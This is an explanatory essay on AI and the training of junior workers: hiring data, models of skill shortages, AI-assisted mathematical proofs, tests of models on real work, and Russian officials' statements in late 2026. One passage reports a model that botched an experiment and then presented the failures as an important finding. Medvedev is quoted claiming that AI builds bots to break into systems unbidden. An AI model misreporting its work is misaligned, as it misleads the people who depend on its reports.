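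Suppose a brilliant engineer used to train four juniors and now needs only two. The other two find jobs with an average engineer. All four are employed, but only two will become brilliant engineers.

Automation can also have the opposite effect in Ide's model. If it saves the best experts enough supervision time, they can run more projects and take on more novices in total, which spreads good practice faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, though he says direct evidence on where juniors end up is scarce. He also makes the strong assumption that novices become exact copies of their mentors. Some pupils outdo their teachers, and AI may itself pass on part of what the best experts know.

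### How a cut in hiring becomes a shortage

*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models how many trained people an economy produces over time. In the model, next year's seniors are this year's seniors who stay, plus the juniors who qualify and stay.

A cut in junior hiring takes years to affect the number of senior specialists. Consider a hypothetical profession with 1,000 seniors, of whom 50 (5%) leave each year. Training takes five years, and 50 juniors qualify each year to replace them. If employers halve junior hiring, the number who qualify each year falls to 25 five years later.

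| Years after the cut | New seniors that year | Total seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 25 | 975 |
| 10 | 25 | 868 |
| 15 | 25 | 784 |
| 20 | 25 | 720 |

For the first four years the cut looks like a pure saving. If employers get worried after ten years and go back to hiring as many juniors as before, the number of seniors still falls for another four years, to 799, because the small cohorts are already in training. It then takes about 14 years to make up half of the shortfall.

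Individual employers have little reason to prevent this. If the profession consists of 100 equal firms and one of them halves its junior hiring, the profession loses one senior every four years. That firm keeps the whole saving and can hire its seniors from the other 99. If all 100 firms halve their junior hiring, the profession loses 25 seniors a year.

The incentive is weaker when experience in one firm is worth little in another. Friebel and colleagues show that such firms promote from within, so they damage their own future value if they stop hiring juniors. Friebel and colleagues also quote a similar point from Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business and called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard".

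Their model also gives a reason to doubt that training will collapse for good. If AI mainly makes workers more productive, firms freeze junior hiring for a time, run short of seniors and then hire many juniors. The ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to what it was. The freeze hurts a "lost cohort" who looked for their first job while it lasted, while those who come after them benefit from the shortage. If AI mainly helps juniors learn faster, each junior is more likely to qualify in a given year, so firms permanently need fewer juniors for each senior. A large enough change of this kind can also start with a temporary hiring freeze and shortage of seniors. A fall in junior hiring can therefore mean that training is failing or that it has become more efficient.

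The example of the made-up profession is based on employers still wanting 1,000 seniors in 20 years. If AI can do most of the seniors' work by then, 720 may be enough. Employers who cut junior hiring now are in effect betting that it will, and by the time they find out whether they were right, it will be too late to train replacements quickly.

### What has happened to junior hiring

Fursenko's claim is about teaching, which payroll records do not measure. However, the records can show whether employers still hire young people, who need a job before they can learn at work.

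The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. In the August 2026 revision, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

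*No Widespread Displacement* (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The 19% is the resulting gap between the two groups (89 / 110 = 0.81). Nearly half of it comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, with little from dismissals or resignations.

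Two further findings fit Fursenko's account. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to complement their own work. Young people also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge. If AI can replace the knowledge graduates bring from university but not the knowledge they would gain at work, they have more trouble getting the jobs where they would gain it.

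Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim that AI caused all of them. The gaps shrink after accounting for education, and some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely. The gaps are also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. When the economists control for overall hiring at each firm, the results point the same way but depend more on the details of the calculation.

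*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

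Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel paths until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, to about 9% below the path of the others after six quarters, while senior employment there showed no such break. Slower hiring caused most of the decline, and juniors who already had jobs left less often than before. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for juniors. This is close to what Fursenko described, because employers were removing beginners' tasks from beginners' jobs.

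The decline began only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over soon. They could not test this directly, but if they are right, it connects Fursenko's two warnings. An employer who overestimates AI will cut junior hiring even though AI cannot yet do the work, and juniors will miss their training because of that mistake. They also say the decline might then be temporary, though some of the damage would last, as in the made-up profession above.

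The newest figures come from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former American commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). That is 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

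The 1.5 million is a weak measure of AI's effect, because it depends on a trend that might have changed even without AI. The report's figures on job advertisements are more relevant to training. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If 40 in every 100 advertisements had been entry-level, that would mean a fall to between 37 and 39, which is noticeable but leaves most of the entry-level share in place.

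### Interest rates, remote work and Denmark

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT came out, and firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Either the higher rates or the cutbacks could have hurt young people most, because firms that want to shrink without dismissing anyone stop hiring.

Interest rates explain the overall slowdown better than they explain its pattern. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. The gap for young workers also kept widening long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that juniors at firms that adopted AI respond differently to unexpected changes in monetary policy.

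The timing still suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs became noticeable only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. Software developers and management consultants rank high on both lists, and electricians and janitors rank low on both. The correlation between the two rankings across occupations is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. A study that accounts only for exposure to AI may therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

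Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors.

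They suggest, plausibly, that a senior finds it harder to supervise and teach someone who is not in the room. In one study they cite, engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their work. If this is the main cause, Fursenko is right that the old way of training is weakening but wrong about why, and spending more days in the office would help more than using less AI.

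The dispute is unresolved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. They measure how many young people have jobs, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure juniors' share of new hires, and the ADP data extend about a year later. Lambert and Schindler's criticism applies most to studies that rely on the exposure of occupations, and they acknowledge that some studies do not. Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of firms is less open to this criticism, although a firm that hires someone to integrate AI may also let its staff work from home.

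The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, such as software development, accounting and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours.

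Early-career employment had also fallen in Denmark in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not reduced it more than other workplaces, even when they also provided training and their own chatbots. If AI were doing the juniors' work, the decline should have been larger where people used it more.

This is hard to reconcile with the American comparison of firms, though the two studies define adoption differently. Encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before AI systems could do many of the longer tasks they do now. If employers cut hiring because of what they expect from AI, those who have not yet adopted it may cut as much as those who have. A comparison between the two groups would then not show the effect.

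In a survey of nearly 1,500 American executives and senior talent leaders by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work, those who expected AI to add entry-level jobs in 2026 outnumbered those who expected cuts by almost 2.7 to 1, according to the CHRO Association's *new data shows a more hopeful outlook for entry level hires*. These expectations deserve less weight than records of actual hiring, which show a decline in occupations exposed to AI.

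That decline is probably real, since it appears in several countries and in very different kinds of data. AI could account for anywhere from a small part of it to most of it. So far "washed out" describes the decline better than "collapsing", and it applies only to some white-collar occupations. None of these studies covers Russia, so they cannot show whether Fursenko was right about his own country.

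### Training on purpose

If beginners' tasks no longer pay for beginners' training, that training needs another source of funding. Kellogg Insight lists some options that follow from Garicano and Rayo's model. Trainees could agree to lower pay for a long time after they qualify, or governments could subsidise apprenticeships with grants or loans. Both are expensive. Rayo prefers to improve universities so that graduates start above the level that AI reaches alone. He wants universities to teach general principles from several disciplines, because people who know these can direct AI and judge its output. These are nearly the same abilities that Fursenko said juniors used to learn from seniors.

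A university probably cannot teach them as well as a job does. A student who misjudges an answer loses marks, but a junior employee may have to explain the mistake to a client, and a senior colleague who knows that client can tell her what she overlooked. Simply putting juniors to work with AI is not enough, though, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less when they had access to AI.

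*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineering, argues that employers can no longer leave this training to chance and have to design it. One participant described giving juniors progressively larger tasks that require them to define the problem themselves and consult the right seniors. The study also recommends that universities require courses whose learning goals AI cannot meet for the student.

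American rules require licensed nuclear reactor operators to practise regularly in a simulator, because machines normally run the plant and operators rarely handle an emergency. An employer could similarly set juniors tasks that AI would do faster, and have seniors check the results. But the regulator makes every nuclear plant pay for this training, whereas a law firm that did it alone would be paying to train its competitors' future staff.

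## Whether expectations of AI are exaggerated and whether they reduce effort

An employer who stops hiring juniors because AI will soon do their work is relying on a forecast, and so is a student who drops mathematics for the same reason. Fursenko implied that such forecasts go further than the facts support when he called the mood around AI a frenzy in August 2026. AI improved a good deal over the next four months.

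### The Riemann hypothesis between August and November

That same month, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that matter among those for which it equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them lie on the line. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised that figure to 67.2%.

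A single zero off the line would refute the hypothesis, so even proving that 99% of zeros lie on it would have left the question open. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* therefore concluded that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In August, a prediction that AI would help prove it before Christmas would have sounded like hype, but it would have been correct.

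The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library certified the proof a day later. They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly this statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several independently written programs then checked the proof itself.

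AI can help solve a problem that defeated people for 167 years, but Alpöge had not been waiting for it to do so. The Riemann hypothesis had interested him since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

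The proof has not put mathematicians out of work either. They know that the hypothesis is true, but somebody still has to work out why. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

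### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's results from the same autumn are better evidence for the expectation Fursenko criticised, because they took much less human work. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

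Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made reported progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, which is a remarkable rate for problems that specialists had left open. But that rate gives a mathematician little reason to abandon a problem on the list, since the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. A better model could do more, and so could the same model with more than one prompt per problem.

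About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. Readers have to find any mistakes in the others themselves. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

In September, OpenAI's internal model had also settled the Navier-Stokes problem, on whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Riemann hypothesis is another of the seven, so in a single autumn AI helped to solve more of these problems than people had solved without it since the prizes were set up in 2000.

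### Ordinary work at a research group

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, so a company can try thousands of problems and keep the proofs that pass. Few other fields have this advantage. Nobody can check a hiring decision or a school reform that way, for example.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried models on some of its own work, where a person has to judge the result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

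*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced if an employee had submitted it.

In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who skimmed the report might well have believed it. Catching the error took someone who understood how the experiment worked, and Fursenko says juniors used to learn this kind of judgement from seniors.

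Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and again none met its standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

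This result makes AI look less capable than it is. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a group removes tasks once AI can do them, AI will always fail most of the tasks that remain. The ban on human help also makes the test stricter than office work, where a new employee can ask a question or get comments on a draft. But the ban is right for testing Fursenko's worry, which is about people who expect AI to do the work without them.

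Results are similar for freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real paid projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, well enough for a client to accept. The best score rose from 2.5% when the index first appeared to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so the best system still failed on about five projects in six. On GDPx, a test of valuable specialist work such as chip design and law, the best model scored 12% in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). The consultancy SemiAnalysis built that test to be hard for the newest models, so the low score partly reflects the test's design.

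The expectation that AI will solve every problem was still far too high in December 2026, if taken literally. Narrower expectations need to be checked individually. A manager is right to expect AI to draw a simple chart, but will probably be disappointed if they expect it to design an experiment unsupervised. Some expectations were too low. In August, almost everyone who thought about the Riemann hypothesis expected too little of AI.

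### Whether belief alone makes people try less

People can hold exaggerated beliefs without changing what they do. The survey by Lee and colleagues linked confidence in AI to less critical thinking, but it could not show which came first.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications and randomly assigned them better AI recommendations, worse ones or none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its advice more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Those with the worse AI also got better at working with it as they went along.

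This is close to what Fursenko described, except that the recruiters' expectations were not exaggerated. The better AI really was better, so they had good reason to rely on it, even though they reduced their effort too much. The experiment also changed both the tool and what people thought of it, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) came nearer to separating them. In the study, 42 people looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that they were told a robot had already inspected. Late in the session, when the robot had missed some defects, the people paired with it found 3.3 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups spent about as long and examined about as much of each board, so the people paired with the robot seem to have noticed less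 of what they looked at. With so few participants, this is suggestive at best.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) used a nonexistent AI as a placebo. They told participants that an AI would adapt the screen during a task that involved telling letters apart. Participants expected the AI to help even when told that it would make them worse, and they did slightly better when they thought it was running. The researchers' analysis suggested that participants gathered more information before answering.

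In that experiment, belief in AI was associated with more effort. The participants thought the AI was helping them with a task they still had to do, whereas Fursenko was talking about people who think AI will do the task for them. Spending a few minutes telling letters apart is also very different from choosing a career. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that high expectations always make people lazy. The experiment also suggests that it is hard to talk people out of their expectations, so a public statement may do little to reduce hype.

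### Careers that people did not start

Belief in AI's abilities could do more damage when people are deciding what to learn than when they are using a chatbot. The best example is from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten.

Medical students had heard Hinton's prediction or similar ones. For *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools, and 49% of them said that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. But hospitals still needed radiologists. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't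 replacing radiologists* (2025). If hospitals and students had all taken Hinton's advice in 2016, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

The survey doesn't show that anyone made less effort, though. Belief in AI turned some students away from radiology, which is a loss if the belief is wrong, but a student who becomes a surgeon instead works just as hard. Some of the 49% would never have chosen radiology anyway.

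In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) studied young people's behaviour through searches for apprenticeship vacancies in Switzerland, and found a strong, lasting drop after ChatGPT appeared. The drop was larger for occupations that involve a lot of thinking or demand good language skills. If young people had only switched between occupations, searches for some of them would have risen, so an overall drop is slightly closer to the giving up that worries Fursenko. But young people who look at fewer vacancies may still take apprenticeships, and the researchers interpreted the drop as a sign of uncertainty. Searches could fall in the same way whether teenagers feared that AI would take a job or trusted it to solve everything.

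Employers' beliefs could matter even more. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right that firms stopped recruiting juniors for work they expected AI to take over, then juniors missed out on training because of a decision employers made for them.

### A simple model of giving up

A small model shows when an exaggerated belief does harm. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that working on a problem costs a person c, and that her work brings a benefit b if AI does not solve the problem. If AI does solve it, her work adds nothing. AI solves it with probability p. Her effort then pays on average when

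(1 − p) × b > c.

If the benefit is 100 and the cost is 20, the effort is worthwhile as long as p is below 0.8. She decides based on her own estimate of p, but her gain or loss depends on its true value.

| Chance she believes | True chance | What she does | Average gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Gives up | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Gives up | −10 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Works | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Works | −10 |

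In the first row, which is Fursenko's case, she wrongly gives up and forgoes 30. In the second row she holds the same belief and is right to stop. The third row has by far the largest exaggeration, but it does no harm because 0.7 is still below the point at which she would quit. Hype matters only when it raises someone's belief past that point, so a survey showing that people overrate AI would not by itself show that they have stopped trying.

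In the last row, she underrates AI and wastes 10 on average, less than the 30 she lost by overrating it. When work takes little effort compared with what it might achieve, too much scepticism about AI is safer than too little. If the effort were valued at 80 instead of 20, she would do better to stop at any probability above 0.2, and too much scepticism would become the larger error. For example, a researcher might spend years on a problem that AI solves before she finishes.

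People can easily get p wrong by estimating it from AI's successes. The woman in the model needs to know how likely AI is to solve the problem without her. She can't learn this from the Riemann proof, because a mathematician steered the search. Suppose that AI would solve a certain kind of problem half the time when working alone, but nine times in ten with an expert guiding it. An expert who sees the nine-in-ten figure in the news and concludes that she can stop working on the problem is in the first row of the table.

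AI can also make her own work easier. If it cuts the effort required from 20 to 5, her work is worthwhile up to a probability of 0.95, so even someone who puts the probability at 0.9 should carry on. High expectations of this kind of help encourage work, as they did for the chemist whose search AI had narrowed to fifty candidates.

### When the effort builds a skill

The model so far counts only the solution. If working on the problem also builds a skill worth s, effort pays when

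(1 − p) × b + s > c.

In the second row of the table, where AI actually solves the problem nine times in ten, the work is worthwhile if the skill is worth more than 10. If the skill is worth more than 20, the work is worthwhile however good AI is.

School exercises are the extreme case. Nobody needs a pupil's answer to a fraction problem, since the teacher already has it, so b is close to zero and the only purpose of the exercise is to build skill. A pupil who correctly believes that AI can solve her homework may wrongly conclude that she needn't do it herself. Better information about AI's abilities won't correct that mistake.

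The value of a skill also depends on a forecast. Suppose a skill will be worth 50 if people still need it in ten years. A student who thinks there is a 60% chance of that values the skill at 30 and keeps studying. A student who thinks the chance is 10% values it at 5 and, in the second row, stops. She may be right, as she would be about calculating square roots by hand, or she may be wrong, like the medical students who ruled out radiology. Hype can therefore do harm by lowering students' forecasts, even when they judge today's AI accurately.

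Warnings about hype like Fursenko's therefore help only where people overestimate AI. Where AI can do the task, telling people to expect less of it would be false and useless, and such cases will become more common if AI keeps improving as it did that autumn.

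## What Russian officials and scientists said and did from August to December 2026

Between August and December 2026, many other Russian officials and scientists spoke about the dangers of AI. None of those quoted below mentioned Fursenko. Some shared his worry about human abilities, and by October the government had made protecting critical thinking a principle of its AI policy. Others talked about machines out of control, accidents, or progress that nobody can stop. Most of the quotations come from state media, which are good evidence of what officials said but not of whether they were right.

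### Control, accidents and the genie

On 11 August, the day of the Council meeting in Novosibirsk, Putin also met students and young scientists there. He asked one student what threats AI might create. The student told Putin he had nothing to fear, and Putin replied that he had never been afraid of anything. RIA Novosti's headline said he had never feared threats from AI, which misrepresented a quip about his own courage as an opinion on technology. At the Council, he talked about what AI could do for Russia and how Russia could contribute to AI. RIA Novosti reported that he wanted "sovereign" Russian models to be trained on data from a planned national genome store and very large research facilities.

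Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was more alarmed. On 28 August he told participants in a new media festival that AI was already joining forces with its "possible partners" and creating bots to break into companies' systems without being told to. He did not name the systems or the companies. According to RIA Novosti, he said one could imagine an apocalyptic scenario from there, and he expected AI to bring both good and bad surprises in the next few years.

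By mid-September he had become scornful of predictions of an AI apocalypse. On the messaging service MAX he accused generative AI developers of being disingenuous when they say they fear for humanity. He wrote that an AI system in charge of a large factory or transport hub certainly could do enormous damage, for example by making aircraft collide or destroying a nuclear power station. He thought that states should agree on principles for using AI but that corporate greed and human passions make this impossible, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported on 14 September.

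The accident Medvedev described is related to Fursenko's warning. AI can wreck a power station only if people have put it in charge of one, and the damage will probably be worse if the operators have stopped checking what it does or can no longer run the plant without it. The first of these problems is automation complacency and the second is deskilling. A student who lets a chatbot do her exercises mostly harms herself, but an air traffic controller who stops watching the screen puts every passenger at risk.

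Kirill Dmitriev, who heads the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund, dismissed calls from industry leaders to slow AI down. According to RT, he wrote on 13 September that the genie cannot be put back in the bottle. A month later, Gennady Krasnikov, the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, also said in an interview that stopping AI is impossible, a view RIA Novosti put in its headline.

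Fursenko asked people to keep making an effort while AI improves, and never asked anyone to stop it, so both men could be right without answering him. Talk of unstoppable progress could even discourage that effort, because a student who hears that nothing can hold AI back may expect it to soon do more without her, and so be quicker to give up.

### Krasnikov on forecasts and on buying chips

Krasnikov's interview also contains a rough way to recognise hype, which is to check whether a field's past forecasts came true. He said that quantum computers had attracted large investments and high hopes for 30 years without a single forecast coming true, while forecasts in microelectronics had proved correct. He expects processors to keep getting a thousand times more powerful every ten years, or roughly doubling every year, and to be a million times more powerful in the 2040s than today. He said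 people should base their forecasts about AI on this.

Forecasts in microelectronics have been more reliable than those in quantum computing, which is a sensible reason to trust them more. But they are about processor speed, while the frenzy Fursenko described is about AI solving people's problems. Although faster chips have helped AI improve, nobody can work out from a chip's speed whether a model will design a sound experiment.

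Krasnikov was also asked why Taiwan makes so many of the world's chips and Russia doesn't. He said that for a long time people in Russia thought there was no point in making something at home when buying it was easier. Fursenko gave almost the same reason for the decline of training in his remarks of 11 August, saying that people find it easier to use AI than to train specialists.

A profession that has stopped training juniors could find itself in a similar position to a country without a chip industry, though Krasnikov did not make this comparison himself. Buying chips made sense for each buyer, and a country could keep doing it for decades before the missing industry became a problem. Building that industry late is expensive. Krasnikov put the cost of one chip factory at tens of billions of dollars and said the state has to take part because the market alone does not work.

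Replacing junior staff with AI is riskier if someone else can cut off access to the model. Medvedev complained on 28 August that Western AI companies are hostile to Russia, according to a headline on RIA Novosti's site. A Russian design office that replaced its juniors with an American model could lose the model and have no juniors to fall back on. Using a Russian model would remove the danger of a foreign cutoff, but the office would still have no juniors in training.

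### Fears for the human mind

Maxim Oreshkin is a deputy head of the presidential administration, where Fursenko also works. At a youth festival in Ekaterinburg on 15 September, he said that people must stay stronger and more many-sided than AI and remain "above" it. He wanted them to use AI for their own development, and said education has to adapt because there will be no future without AI, RT reported.

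People cannot stay stronger than AI at everything. Within ten weeks AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Oreshkin's goal of staying above AI makes more sense if it means people should keep setting AI's tasks and judging its answers. Fursenko said seniors used to teach juniors those two skills, so Oreshkin's goal depends on training that Fursenko thinks is disappearing.

The most extreme warning came from Mikhail Shvydkoy, the president's special representative for international cultural cooperation. On 24 September he told a cultural forum in St Petersburg that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, are already degrading human consciousness, and called this perhaps the most acute problem of all. He argued that earlier tools that made life easier had altered the body's functions, and that the brain will also change, beginning to degrade once the use of AI reaches its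 peak. RIA Novosti reports that he saw culture and spiritual development as the way to prevent this. According to the business newspaper Vedomosti, he also said there must be no let-up in regulating AI.

Neither Kosmyna's EEG recordings nor the studies of endoscopists showed that anyone's brain had deteriorated. The kind of bodily changes Shvydkoy has in mind also take many generations, and ChatGPT had been available for less than four years when he spoke.

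His remedy is also too general. Reading novels may do a young lawyer a lot of good, but she learns to spot a bad clause in a contract by reading contracts and having someone check her work.

Roman Karmanov, who runs a fund for cultural projects, gave a milder warning at the same forum. According to the television channel Zvezda, he said that *excessive* dependence on AI's decisions may degrade people's minds. This claim is easier to defend because it allows for harmless uses, but it needs some account of how much dependence is excessive.

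Alexey Fedorov, the head of the Russian Quantum Center, a research organisation, was much calmer. RT asked him on 28 September about the risk that people will hand all their thinking over to AI, and he replied that the risk wasn't new. He said that when he was at school, some pupils copied their homework from published books of worked answers and couldn't tell the teacher how they had calculated a logarithm. He sees AI as a nearly universal book of this kind, but expects people with critical thinking skills to use it as an assistant instead.

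This fits the experiments better than Shvydkoy's warning does. The Turkish pupils who had the plain chatbot were in much the same position as Fedorov's classmates. The teacher's question about the logarithm was in effect a small exam without AI.

I think something about it is new, though. An answer book covered one textbook and was no use to anyone who had left school. A chatbot can also explain the logarithm, so a pupil can prepare for the teacher's question without having solved the problem. At best, she will understand it by the time she has finished preparing. Employers also never stopped hiring graduates because of answer books. Fedorov's comparison works for schools but leaves out the workplace, which was the subject of Fursenko's second warning.

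Two others also worried about ready-made answers. On 5 October, the news site Regions.ru reported that Anton Nemkin, a member of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had said that pupils who regularly do their homework with AI may know less and come to rely on prompts. On 7 October, the scientist Yury Chekhovich published a column in Izvestia called "A Society of Ready-Made Answers". The newspaper's summary is more hopeful than the title, describing it as a column about how to make AI an amplifier of human intelligence and an ally in education.

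### The education ministry's advice to schools

The Ministry of Education produced the most detailed measure of these months, a set of recommendations on AI in schools that Russian media began reporting on 12 September. Education minister Sergei Kravtsov said that AI opens up new possibilities but that teachers need guidance on how to use it, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The recommendations allow pupils different uses of AI depending on their year at school.

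| School years | Approximate age | What pupils may do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7–10 | Nothing on their own, only with a teacher's help |
| 5–9 | 11–15 | With the teacher's permission, find and organise information, get difficult ideas explained, visualise material and test hypotheses |
| 10–11 | 16–17 | All of this, plus projects and research, including data analysis, forecasting models and automated calculations |

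Pupils of any age may not use AI in exams or other work where they must show their own knowledge. They also may not hand in a text or project that AI produced entirely and call it their own.

The ministry's methodological recommendations advise schools and do not have the force of law, so a headline on Govorit Moskva's site overstated them by announcing that the ministry had banned younger pupils from using AI. Their effect will depend largely on whether schools write them into their own rules, and even then a school has little control over what a ten-year-old does on a phone at home.

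Some of the advice agrees well with the experiments, such as letting pupils ask AI for explanations and having them sit exams without it. Written guidance helped learners in Gallegos's experiment but did not raise exam scores in Nottingham, so the recommendations may change what pupils do without improving what they learn.

The rule on generated work covers only texts that AI produced entirely, so a pupil who rewrites the first paragraph and pastes in the rest could argue that she has kept to it, even though she has learned very little.

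The document's best idea is a classroom exercise in which, according to Vesti, a teacher can ask pupils to find a mistake in an AI answer, check its reasoning and justify the right solution themselves. Pupils would practise the judgement that Fursenko fears junior staff no longer learn at work. The exercise will get harder to run as AI makes fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so teachers may have to plant the errors themselves.

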